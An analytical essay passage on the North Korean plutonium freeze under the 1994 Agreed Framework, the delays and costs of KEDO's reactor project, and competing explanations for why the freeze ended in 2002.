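Most of these dates come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site* and from KEDO itself. When the concrete was poured, the first reactor was due in 2007 or later. The project was about a third complete when it ended. Spending estimates range from more than $1.5 billion, in a news report carried by SpaceWar, to nearly $2 billion.

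North Korea received little of this money. A former KEDO official wrote in 38 North's *KEDO* (2021) that almost all of it went to factories in Japan and South Korea. Workers had to bring every pipe and nail to the site by sea.

Several governments contributed to the delay. North Korea refused for months to accept reactors described as South Korean. In 2001 it withdrew its workers in a pay dispute, and KEDO replaced them mostly with ethnic Koreans from Uzbekistan. Japan held up an environmental report because the report called the sea off the site the "East Sea".

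More US money would have helped with the oil, but it would not by itself have produced a working reactor by 2003, because other problems remained. Aoki notes that North Korea's electricity grid could not have handled even one of the reactors. Upgrading it would have cost more than $1 billion, and no KEDO member wanted to pay. The United States and North Korea also needed a nuclear cooperation agreement before the main components could be delivered, and the suppliers wanted to know who would pay for an accident.

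### Did North Korea ever intend to comply?

One explanation for the collapse is that North Korea never meant to give up nuclear weapons and used the deal to buy time. President George W. Bush also blamed North Korea. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, he said in March 2003 that his predecessor had entered the agreement in good faith and that the United States had honoured its side.

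Evidence supports this explanation. North Korea's 1992 declaration was false, and throughout the freeze it refused to let inspectors check its past nuclear activities. It also secretly bought centrifuge technology and kept the reprocessing plant in working order.

Christopher Lawrence, a professor of international affairs at Georgetown University, argued in *Normalization by Other Means* (2020) that the freeze would have been a strange way to buy time. North Korea froze its quickest route to a large arsenal when its enrichment work was limited to modest studies. In return it asked for reactors that it could not fuel or run without foreign help. The two larger gas-graphite reactors, which would have supplied most of its plutonium, fell into ruin during the freeze.

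This is a good objection to the idea of a fixed plan from 1994, but it does not prove good faith. North Korea risked sanctions and possibly air strikes that year if it continued production, so a government that wanted bombs eventually could have decided that a pause was safer. It could also have been undecided and started buying centrifuges in case the deal failed. The purchases fit either motive, and nobody outside North Korea has seen the internal records that might settle the question.

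Bad faith also does not explain why the freeze ended when it did. If North Korea had always intended to end the freeze, it could have done so in 1998, when oil deliveries were late and some of the spent fuel was not yet in cans. It threatened to reprocess that fuel but did not.

### The American choice in 2002

Jeffrey Lewis and Leon Sigal accept that North Korea was working on enrichment but put more weight on how the United States responded. Lewis argued in 38 North that the Bush administration could have kept the plutonium freeze and treated enrichment the way the Clinton administration had treated North Korea's missiles, as a serious problem to deal with in a further agreement. He asked why the United States should respond to bad behaviour by freeing North Korea from its promise not to make plutonium.

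At least one senior official, John Bolton, wanted the deal to end. He later described the enrichment intelligence as "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework".

Sigal, also writing in 38 North, argues that verification should detect a militarily important breach before a government gets far with it. He thinks a smaller breach may deserve a response but is not reason enough to cancel an agreement. By that standard, the important question in 2002 was how soon North Korea could enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and US agencies did not know.

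*Did North Korea Cheat* argues that the administration used sketchy data to present a worst case as fact. The later record supports only part of this. North Korea did have an enrichment programme, and Lewis rejects the claim that it was purely civilian. But US officials knew much less about its size and progress than their public statements suggested.

Hubbard, defending the administration, said it had supported the Agreed Framework until it found that North Korea had violated the agreement, and that it could not then carry on with "business as usual". Washington would have been paying for oil for a government that it believed was secretly developing a second way to make nuclear weapons. The KEDO board that suspended the oil shipments also included South Korea, Japan and the European Union.

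These were strong political reasons to act, but they did not force the United States to stop the oil when it did. Deliveries continued in 2000, when the Clinton administration already had suspicions about enrichment. At late-1990s prices, another year of oil would have cost about $50 million to $70 million. In exchange, the seals would probably have stayed on 25 kilograms of plutonium while the two governments argued about enrichment.

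Critics of the US decision to stop the oil shipments cannot show that North Korea would otherwise have kept the freeze. In the winter of 2002–03, North Korea could have protested about the oil and left the spent fuel sealed, or accepted the IAEA's offer to keep inspectors at the restarted plants. Instead, it expelled the inspectors and reprocessed the fuel.

### The reactors as a test of American commitment

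Lawrence offers a different explanation, which starts from North Korea's choice of light-water reactors. Coal-fired power stations would have been a cheaper source of electricity, quicker to build and easier to connect to its grid. Yet North Korea made the reactors one of its main demands, and then risked the whole deal in an argument over which country would supply them.

His answer draws on what the political scientist James Fearon calls a commitment problem. Two governments may both prefer a deal to continued conflict but fail to reach one because one of them would later have a reason to break it. The United States was negotiating mainly because of North Korea's plutonium plants. Once North Korea had dismantled them, it would have had little leverage to hold Washington to its promise of normal relations.

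Reactors could reduce this problem because construction makes up around 70 percent of the cost of nuclear power, and the money already spent is lost if the project stops before the reactor is finished. A finished reactor then needs foreign fuel, training and safety help for decades. According to Lawrence, North Korea therefore saw each stage of construction as evidence that the United States and its allies intended to stay in the relationship. The allies would also gain leverage over North Korea, because they could cut off the fuel for much of its electricity.

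On this view, the argument over the supplier arose because North Korea doubted American intentions and so wanted the United States to bear the cost. Robert Gallucci, who led the US negotiators, told Lawrence that the project would have meant the United States was "hardwired in".

Congress barred spending US money on the reactors. Lawrence says it also limited the total US contribution to about $30 million a year, although Thomas told the 1998 hearing that Congress had approved $38 million for that year, plus a conditional $10 million. South Korea and Japan paid nearly all the construction costs, so a new US administration could abandon the project without losing much US money.

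Lawrence also argues that North Korea adjusted its nuclear work to KEDO's progress. He dates the country's renewed interest in centrifuges to 1997, when the reactors were behind schedule and KEDO was in debt. In 1998, North Korea threatened to reprocess fuel during the worst of the oil delays, which also fits his argument.

The theory fits 2001 and 2002 less well. By then KEDO had begun excavating, and it poured the first concrete eight weeks before James Kelly's visit to Pyongyang. Yet according to the CIA, North Korea was buying centrifuge materials in large quantities during this period. The new administration's hostility may have mattered more to North Korea than the progress on construction. But if either good or bad news from Washington can explain any change in North Korean behaviour, the theory becomes hard to test.

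Lawrence relied heavily on interviews with American officials, most conducted more than 20 years after the negotiations. Two of these officials, Mitchell Reiss and Gary Samore, saw the reactors simply as something North Korea insisted on, and blamed the deal's collapse entirely on North Korean cheating. Lawrence's account explains why the deal was weak more convincingly than why it ended in December 2002. Slow construction of the reactors left both governments with less to lose, but construction had already been slow for years by then.

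### What limits how long a freeze can last

The freeze had not ended for technical reasons by 2002, although equipment wears out, sealed fuel corrodes and old evidence decays. The inspectors were still at work and their seals were intact. The agency could have replaced worn seals and cameras for as long as North Korea let it in.

The condition of the fuel would probably have caused problems first. North Korea said that about half the cans eventually leaked. The first shipment of fuel abroad had to wait for key reactor components, which were due in about mid-2005, and by then some rods would have been in water for 11 years. US crews might have had to put much of the fuel in new cans, which would have been expensive but not a reason to end the monitoring.

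North Korea maintained its small reactor and reprocessing plant during the freeze and was able to restart both within about two months. It could not do the same for the larger reactors. As idle plants decay, a threat to restart them becomes less useful in negotiations, so a government unhappy with a deal may prefer to leave early, while it can still restart them.

The ageing evidence threatened the next stage of the deal, though not the freeze directly. Verifying North Korea's past production would have taken three to four years and had not begun by 2002. Even without the dispute over enrichment, the Agreed Framework was therefore heading for a crisis around 2005, when KEDO would have had to withhold the key components or the United States would have had to change the terms.

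The political limits were much tighter. North Korea could end access whenever it chose, and it removed the inspectors within ten days of starting to cut seals. Until then it had held back because it valued the deal, and that value depended on oil and reactors that other governments had to pay for every year. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress within weeks of its signing, and in 2001 a president more sceptical than the one whose government had negotiated it took office.

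The record for late 2002 supports a political explanation for the end of the freeze. The immediate trigger was KEDO's suspension of oil shipments over North Korea's secret purchases. Four weeks later, North Korea announced the end of the freeze and cited the lost oil as its reason. It gave the same reason when it left the NPT, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). No problem with the plants, the fuel or the monitoring equipment forced either government to act.

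It is harder to say how much each decision contributed. The enrichment intelligence, the change of president and the end of the oil deliveries all came within two years, and there is no similar freeze in which only one of them happened. The second shutdown at Yongbyon offers limited evidence. By December 2008 the United States had delivered all 200,000 tons of oil it had promised for that phase, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). North Korea still expelled the inspectors four months later, so one country's prompt delivery was not enough to keep the monitoring going. But other countries still owed oil, and the second shutdown involved the same mistrust in the same country, so it is not an independent test.

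The freeze lasted eight years, but one case cannot show how long such agreements usually last. The seals, cameras and canned fuel might have lasted longer, because none had failed badly enough to stop the monitoring before it ended. A country with a different government or less to gain from plutonium might have stayed in the agreement much longer or left much sooner.
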